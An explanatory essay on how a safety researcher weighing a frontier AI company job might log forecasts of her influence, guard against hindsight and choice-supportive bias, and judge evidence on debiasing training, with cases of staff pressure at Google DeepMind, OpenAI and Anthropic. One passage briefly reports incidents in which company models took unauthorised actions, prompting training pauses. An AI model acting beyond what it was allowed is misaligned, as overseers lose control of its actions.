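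The score measures how well Mira predicted her year, not how much she changed. An employee who correctly expects to achieve nothing gets a perfect 0. To estimate what she changed, Mira has to go back through her entries. She thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the company would have adopted a similar safety test if the runner-up had been in her job, because a colleague was already working on one. She therefore gets credit for 0.3 of a test. She also thinks her product work brought a more capable model to market two months sooner, and that the runner-up would have done the same with probability 0.7. Her share of the speed-up is 0.3 × 2 months, or about 18 days.

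Mira described the runner-up before she started, and her description doesn't fit the tempting claim that this person would certainly have done the product work but never thought of the test. She can also test her estimates a little. Anna can make her own estimates without seeing Mira's. If Mira's colleagues raise all her usual objections while she is on leave, Mira has been giving herself too much credit.

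She can't tell from the log whether 0.3 of a safety test is worth 18 days. But she took the job believing that her research would be worth more than any time lost, and she can now compare that belief with the figures she recorded.

### Why memory is no substitute

Mira may think she would remember saying 40%. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this kind of memory in students in Israel. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their own figures.

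About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The opposite error, remembering lower probabilities for events they believed had not happened, was weaker and could have been due to chance. On the trend lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, someone who had said 40% would remember saying about 69% if they believed the event had happened and about 32% if they believed it had not.

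Other students had made no forecasts and were only asked what they would have predicted. They showed much the same hindsight bias, so making a forecast seems to give little protection unless one goes back and reads it. By December, Mira may feel she always knew the job would involve a fair amount of product work, when she had given that a 10% chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that people who forget having been surprised see less need to improve.

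People can also misremember their options in ways that favour the one they chose. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had 142 students choose between two job candidates, each with four good and four bad features. Five minutes later, the students had to say which candidate each feature belonged to. Their answers favoured the candidate they had chosen by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. This bias mostly involved good features, and it extended to features that neither candidate had. Similarly, Mira might remember the company promising uninterrupted research time when it was the non-profit that did.

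A review by Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, found solid evidence for this kind of mix-up when people have to recognise features from a list, but much weaker evidence for other errors, such as misremembering a figure or forgetting a drawback. People generally showed the bias after choosing freely, but not when somebody had assigned them an option. The delays it reports were two days at most, and most of the choices were imaginary. These experiments don't show how Mira will remember her two offers after a year, but she can avoid the problem by keeping the page she sent her critical reader.

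### What keeping score does for forecasters

There is less evidence that scoring would also make Mira a better judge of her own influence. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, so a person's past scores can help predict how accurate their next forecasts will be. But Mira has only five results a year, far too few to separate skill from luck.

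*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found support, in the same series of tournaments, for three ways of improving accuracy: training in probability, working in teams, and "tracking", which meant putting the best forecasters together. Receiving a score wasn't one of them. The benefits of training and teams are also in dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and questioned Mellers and colleagues' interpretation.

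Mira can get feedback sooner by adding forecasts with short deadlines. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes a small trial in which English public health trainees answered nine questions in one round and eight in the next, all about events within the next three months. Each quarter, Mira could forecast whether the legal department will clear her latest paper.

The people in these studies were all forecasting public events, and none were logging their own influence at work. Mira can also make some of her forecasts come true, for example by rushing out a trivial paper in December, so she should say in advance what sort of paper counts. The best reason to keep the log is that she would otherwise misremember the year, and she shouldn't count on the scores to improve her judgement.

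### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist, spent the first months of 2026 trying to influence Google from inside. He first wanted it to stop serving the agencies behind two fatal shootings by federal officers. He then tried to stop it from selling AI to the Pentagon without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) gives dates, so it reads much like a log:

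| When | What he tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud | Nobody replied |
| Late February | Organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | About 250 colleagues signed |
| March | Found signers for a court brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon | Dean and others signed |
| March | Asked Dean to head a new review body for military contracts | Dean didn't take up the idea |
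| April | Offered Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules | Hassabis sent him to policy staff, who gave no verdict before Google signed |

The contract, reported on 27 April, allowed "any lawful government purpose". It included a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, but Turner notes that this wording isn't binding. He left on 9 June without another job.

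He is careful about credit. He brought in 8 of the brief's 18 signers from Google DeepMind, and he quotes a *New York Times* report that the Google signatures made some Pentagon officials warier of the company. Those officials also remembered that Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests, so his signers weren't the only cause. He knew of one other senior person working hard against the deal. As for who might have held his job instead, he describes the "responsible" research scientist as someone who posts a tweet and sends their manager a concerned message. By that standard he did far more than a replacement would have, but Google still signed the deal, and he couldn't point to any binding concession. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, though he thinks Google could then have walked away.

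In a shorter version, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner asks when insiders' influence would produce a binding provision if it couldn't in this case. His experience should lower anyone's estimate of what one researcher can do about a contract the government badly wants. But it was an unusually hard test, since the government had just threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms. His essay also mentions that Google left a $100 million contest for drone technology in February after an internal ethics review. Insiders may have more influence over decisions like that.

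Dean didn't take up the proposal. Turner writes that he had expected this but had thought the odds good enough to try. That may be right, but hindsight bias would feel the same, and readers have no published earlier estimate of the odds to check it against. He did put a different forecast in writing. Senior managers kept telling him that Google wouldn't sign, and in March he circulated a memo arguing that it probably would.

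Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would have contained something binding. That inference holds only if such a threat would almost certainly have worked. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dean left in August to found a company, and Turner says there is no public evidence that he left because of the deal.

### Decisions that staff changed

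OpenAI employees objected to the company's links with Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff pressed the head of global affairs at a tense meeting in May 2026, and on 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff for this, based on internal messages. But one of the fund's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". An employee who recorded the post as a success would still need to find out whether OpenAI's relationship with the fund had changed.

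More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter and partly because they were investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. If Mira had signed, she could claim almost none of the credit, since the runner-up might have signed too and the letter would have looked the same with one name fewer. The organisers could claim much more.

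Staff also seem to win when their own interests are at stake. Meta paused an AI training programme after employees objected to the data it collected at work (IBTimes UK, *Watching Really Smart People*, 2026), though this is weaker evidence that they could win on behalf of the public. In other cases their influence is unclear. OpenAI's Sam Altman announced in March that he was renegotiating an "opportunistic and sloppy" Pentagon deal (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026), but an employee who had complained couldn't tell from the announcement whether the complaint had mattered.

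A success can also be reversed. Google's 2018 principles, which Turner attributes to pressure from employees, ruled out AI for weapons. An employee who closed their log a year later would have recorded a clear win, but Google removed the ban in February 2025. Mira should review her old entries every year.

She can't learn from these cases how often insiders succeed. Companies keep most internal arguments confidential, and people who resign in frustration are more likely to write an essay than people who got a test extended by a week.

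### Two departures without a tally

People also leave for reasons that have little to do with what they managed to change. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after only four months. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. His reason was a prediction about the company, and four months would have been too short to judge his own influence anyway. He left two months before his first shares would have vested, so he gave up any gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

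Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. He argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that the public won't support restraint while it can't see what the companies are doing. He expects to help more at METR by showing that independent checks are possible. His essay doesn't list what he tried to change at Anthropic, so readers can't tell whether he found his influence there small or just expected to have more outside.

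Leaving is also an attempt at influence, and people can log it the same way. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, and two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of it, but neither counts as a changed decision. If Mira had chosen the non-profit, her first forecast might have been "A company will delay or change a release because of a fault I found: 30%". She would also have had to ask whether the non-profit's second-choice candidate would have found the same fault.

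## Whether training in debiasing carries over to a real decision

Suppose Mira took a short course on biases a year before the company's offer. She learned to consider the opposite, ignore sunk costs and distrust small samples, and did well on the final test. The course will help her now only if she applies it outside a classroom, after a year without reminders, to biases it may not have covered. Most research doesn't show whether people do this. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) point out in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that most studies test people straight after the training, on the type of task they have just practised.

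### The average effect of a course

The largest review of such courses is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025). They found 54 randomised trials, with 10,941 participants and 383 effect sizes. They pooled 160 effects from 41 of the trials and estimated that training reduced students' biases, compared with a control condition, by an average effect size of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

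That is a small effect. Suppose half of untrained students would make a certain mistake, and that students' susceptibility to it follows a bell curve. If the course moved the curve by 0.26 standard deviations, the share who make the mistake would fall from 50% to about 40%. At the ends of the confidence interval, it would fall to 35% or 44%.

Even this may be too optimistic, because Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every study had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. They also saw some risk of publication bias, which may have inflated the results on moral licensing too.

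According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce, probably because people rarely find out how often they are wrong and a course can tell them. It was harder to stop students from judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, hardly changed. Members of the research team write in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that students can understand this bias and still look for information that confirms their beliefs. Confirmation bias is probably the bias in the review that is closest to Mira's problem.

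### From the biases taught to other biases

Skill in one kind of judgement often doesn't extend to others. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) mentions that weather forecasters give well-calibrated chances of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, can change their preference between two treatments when the same results are described as survival rates instead of death rates.

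Morewedge and colleagues had better results with training designed to be general. In two experiments, people either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Each covered three biases, including confirmation bias in the first experiment and anchoring in the second. The videos explained the biases and how to counter them. The games also had players make decisions, gave them feedback on how biased those decisions were, and let them practise. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% at both points. People also improved on types of problem that weren't in the training.

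This result is much better than the meta-analysis would suggest, especially for confirmation bias. This may be because the game was a better course, since Swaryandini's team also found that games worked better than lectures. But the tests still measured biases that the training had covered. Korteling and colleagues add that the anchoring questionnaire was too unreliable to support any conclusion about that bias.

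A broader course did less well. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, trained people on ten biases by having them look for similarities between situations in which the same bias occurs. Korteling and colleagues report that after four weeks, the only clear improvement was in a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring sample size. The other biases included overconfidence and the sunk cost fallacy, which someone deciding whether to leave a job is more likely to need help with.

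This research gives Mira little reason to think that a course on statistical errors would keep her desire for $370,000 a year from biasing her decision. If she can choose a course, she should look for one that has her practise on conflicts of interest and gives her feedback.

### From the classroom to an unannounced decision

During a course, students know they are being tested for bias. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman have argued that people may correct a bias when prompted, but that ordinary life provides no such prompts. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, examined this objection by testing students without their knowledge.

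A business school in Paris offered its students a free training session, and nearly all of them signed up. In the session they played one of the games from the earlier experiments, about an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour. In one of their ordinary classes, with different staff, the students also decided whether a racing team should stay in a race or withdraw at a considerable cost. Nobody told them the two were connected. Some had already played the game when they made this decision, while others were booked for a later session.

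The exercise is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One graph shows the temperatures at which the racing team's engine has failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph, on a different scale, shows the races in which it didn't fail. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. Those who already favour racing may see nothing alarming in the first graph and not check the second.

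Of the 182 trained students, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of the 108 untrained ones. The training seems to have changed the decision of about 13 students in every 100, though most trained students still made the wrong choice. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally said that training made students 29% less likely to choose badly, but the journal's website now says 19%. The results support 19%, since (72.2 − 58.8) ÷ 72.2 is about 0.19. Korteling and colleagues misread the relative reduction as the share of students who benefited.

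In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not clearly more arguments against it. The training may have worked by making them less willing to gather support for their first idea. Sellier and colleagues caution that students could also have written their reasons after deciding.

The researchers didn't assign the students at random, so those who booked early sessions may already have been more careful. They scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the difference in decisions remained after Sellier and colleagues controlled for this test and for grades. It also held among the 50 students who played within a day of the class, a very small group. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The students also had no personal stake in racing, because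 none of them would have lost real money by withdrawing.

Results with professionals are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after debiasing training. In another study, similar training did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019) reports that an online course helped, but that considering the opposite had no effect on decisions in the one study that tested it. CREST's *What reduces implicit bias in high-stakes professional judgement* draws on 38 studies, mostly about race and gender. It concludes that anti-bias training may raise awareness but does not consistently make decisions fairer.

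### From this month to next year

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after their training or measured their behaviour in a realistic setting outside it. Only 12 studies qualified, and 11 used games or videos. Most found that games still had an effect at the follow-up, but no follow-up came later than 12 weeks. Only the study with the racing team measured behaviour outside the training. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life, and called for studies lasting at least a year.

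Some of the improvement after a course may come from taking the same kind of test again. In one of the 12 studies, people who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later.

In a newer study, *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) did wait more than a year. They followed 113 students who took a critical thinking class for a semester and 284 who took other philosophy classes. The class taught rules such as the sunk cost rule, which is not to count money or time already spent. Students first agreed to each rule in an easy case, then spent the rest of the semester learning to recognise harder cases where it applied. One easy case for the sunk cost rule was about somebody who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have put into it.

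To test them, the researchers asked how much reason a set of facts gave to accept a conclusion, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The facts gave little or no reason, so lower ratings were better. Sixteen months after the class, 94 students answered new questions of the same kind. For those 94, the table shows how much lower the trained students' ratings were than the others'.

| Mistake | End of the class | 16 months later |
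|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 1.94 | 1.59 |
| Forgetting that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 2.82 | 1.07 |
| Counting sunk costs | 3.84 | 2.31 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 3.06 | 2.63 |

The trained students' lead shrank for all four mistakes but was still large. A fifth rule, about the gambler's fallacy, showed no clear benefit, perhaps because most students already got that question right.

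The students had chosen their own classes, and only 28 of the 94 were trained. Those 28 were already 0.8 points ahead on sunk costs before the class began. The follow-up used the same format as the earlier tests and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the class, so trained students may have recognised the kind of question and remembered what their teacher wanted. Still, the study suggests that the effects of a semester of practice can last, which Mira shouldn't expect of a short course.

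### When people have a reason not to use the tool

Most of these courses correct mistakes that people have no motive to make. A student who infers a cause from a correlation loses nothing by correcting the mistake. But Mira could lose a very well-paid job if she notices that her argument is weak, so she has a reason not to examine it.

Bishop and colleagues describe something similar in their students. Students who accept the rule about correlations may not see that it applies to the death penalty, and may settle that question on ideological grounds. Their teacher could remind them in class that they had agreed to the rule, but Mira would have to remind herself when she didn't want to.

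She could also use her training only on arguments she dislikes. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students tested their saliva with a paper strip that never changed colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they had a medical problem, and others believed it meant they were healthy. Repeating a medical test is sensible, but those who thought the strip showed a problem were more likely to do it. They also waited longer before accepting the result.

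Suppose a critic tells Mira that safety researchers at frontier companies publish less after they join. She replies, correctly, that this is only a correlation, because people who want to publish may choose other jobs. The recruiter then tells her that safety researchers there get more done than those at non-profits. This is also only a correlation, since the company may hire people who were already more productive, but she writes it down as a reason to accept. She should have questioned the recruiter's claim in the same way as the critic's.

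As a simple precaution, Mira could keep a list of her objections. Each time she rejects an argument, she writes down the general objection, such as "no comparison group", and checks whether it also applies to the best argument for the other side. Nobody has tested this, but a friend could check the list without knowing anything about AI.

### Whether better reasoners are more polarised

If people use their skill selectively, those with the most skill might end up with the most biased views. The best-known evidence for this is in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, where Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) gave 1,111 Americans a table of made-up results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among people who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. People who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them got better compared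 with 84% of the others, but the cream seems to work if one only compares 223 with 107.

People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime. In that version, numerical skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so Democrats and Republicans with strong numerical skills disagreed more than those with weak ones. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people with strong skills did the harder calculation only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

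Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) also found in survey data that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over subjects including climate change and human evolution. They did not find this pattern for genetically modified food.

However, later experiments cast doubt on the effect of numerical skill. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the gun-ban experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* and did not find clear evidence that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical skill and this bias in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

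Researchers also dispute what the original result would mean. People with different politics usually start with different beliefs about gun bans, and it can be reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that such studies often fail to separate these prior beliefs from political loyalty. Mira could make the same defence if she had good grounds for her first opinion of the company, but not if she formed it after hearing the salary.

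These studies compared people who already differed in skill and didn't train anybody, so they provide no direct evidence that a course would make Mira more biased. The failed replications make that less of a worry, but they don't show that skill protects people against bias.

### Training the person or changing the setting

An alternative to training people is to change how a decision is presented to them, for example by making the better option the default or showing all the options side by side. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on these two approaches. Of these, 32 tried to improve people's thinking through training, warnings or feedback, 62 changed how the decision was presented, and 6 did both. None compared the two approaches directly, so nobody knows which works better. Of the 62 experiments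 on presentation, 22 were conducted in the field, compared with 5 of the 32 on people's thinking.

Fasolo and colleagues suggest that training may suit rare, uncertain and complex decisions. Setting a good default requires knowing which option is better, whereas a trained person can apply a general method to an unfamiliar situation. This is a proposal for future research, not a result. It also assumes that people will use the method, which is doubtful when they have a reason not to.

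Some changes to the setting don't require anyone to know the right answer. When a friend covers the salary in Mira's offer letter, neither of them needs to know which job is better, and Mira doesn't have to notice her own bias or remember her course. Fasolo and colleagues describe another example. An irrelevant extra job offer can make one of two jobs look better, and reminding people that they might regret their choice reduced this effect.

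Mira could use both approaches. Because of her training, she might remember to give the letters to her friend, and after that the precaution wouldn't depend on her being fair-minded.

### Decisions that nobody has tested

No trial covers a decision like Mira's, which is large, personal, rare and without a known right answer. Researchers usually measure bias by counting wrong answers, which they can do in the racing exercise because it has a right answer. Fasolo and colleagues left out studies in which the best option depended on a person's own preferences, because they couldn't tell whether those decisions had improved. Mira's choice depends partly on her values and partly on how two organisations will affect a risk that nobody can measure well.

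She will also get very little feedback, and feedback seems to be what makes training work. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* jokes that life gives people feedback on their career choices about 20 years too late. The researchers are now using their findings to help high school students make career decisions. They also say learning about sunk costs helped them abandon projects of their own that weren't working, though they call this an anecdote.

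Researchers could still detect bias in a trial without knowing which job each person should take. They could train a randomly chosen half of a large group of applicants, then tell some people in each half the salary before they judge how useful the job is and tell the rest afterwards. If untrained applicants rate well-paid jobs as more useful when they see the salary first, and trained applicants don't, the training has made judgement less dependent on the money. The researchers would also have to check which jobs the applicants chose, since people can give a fair estimate and then ignore it.
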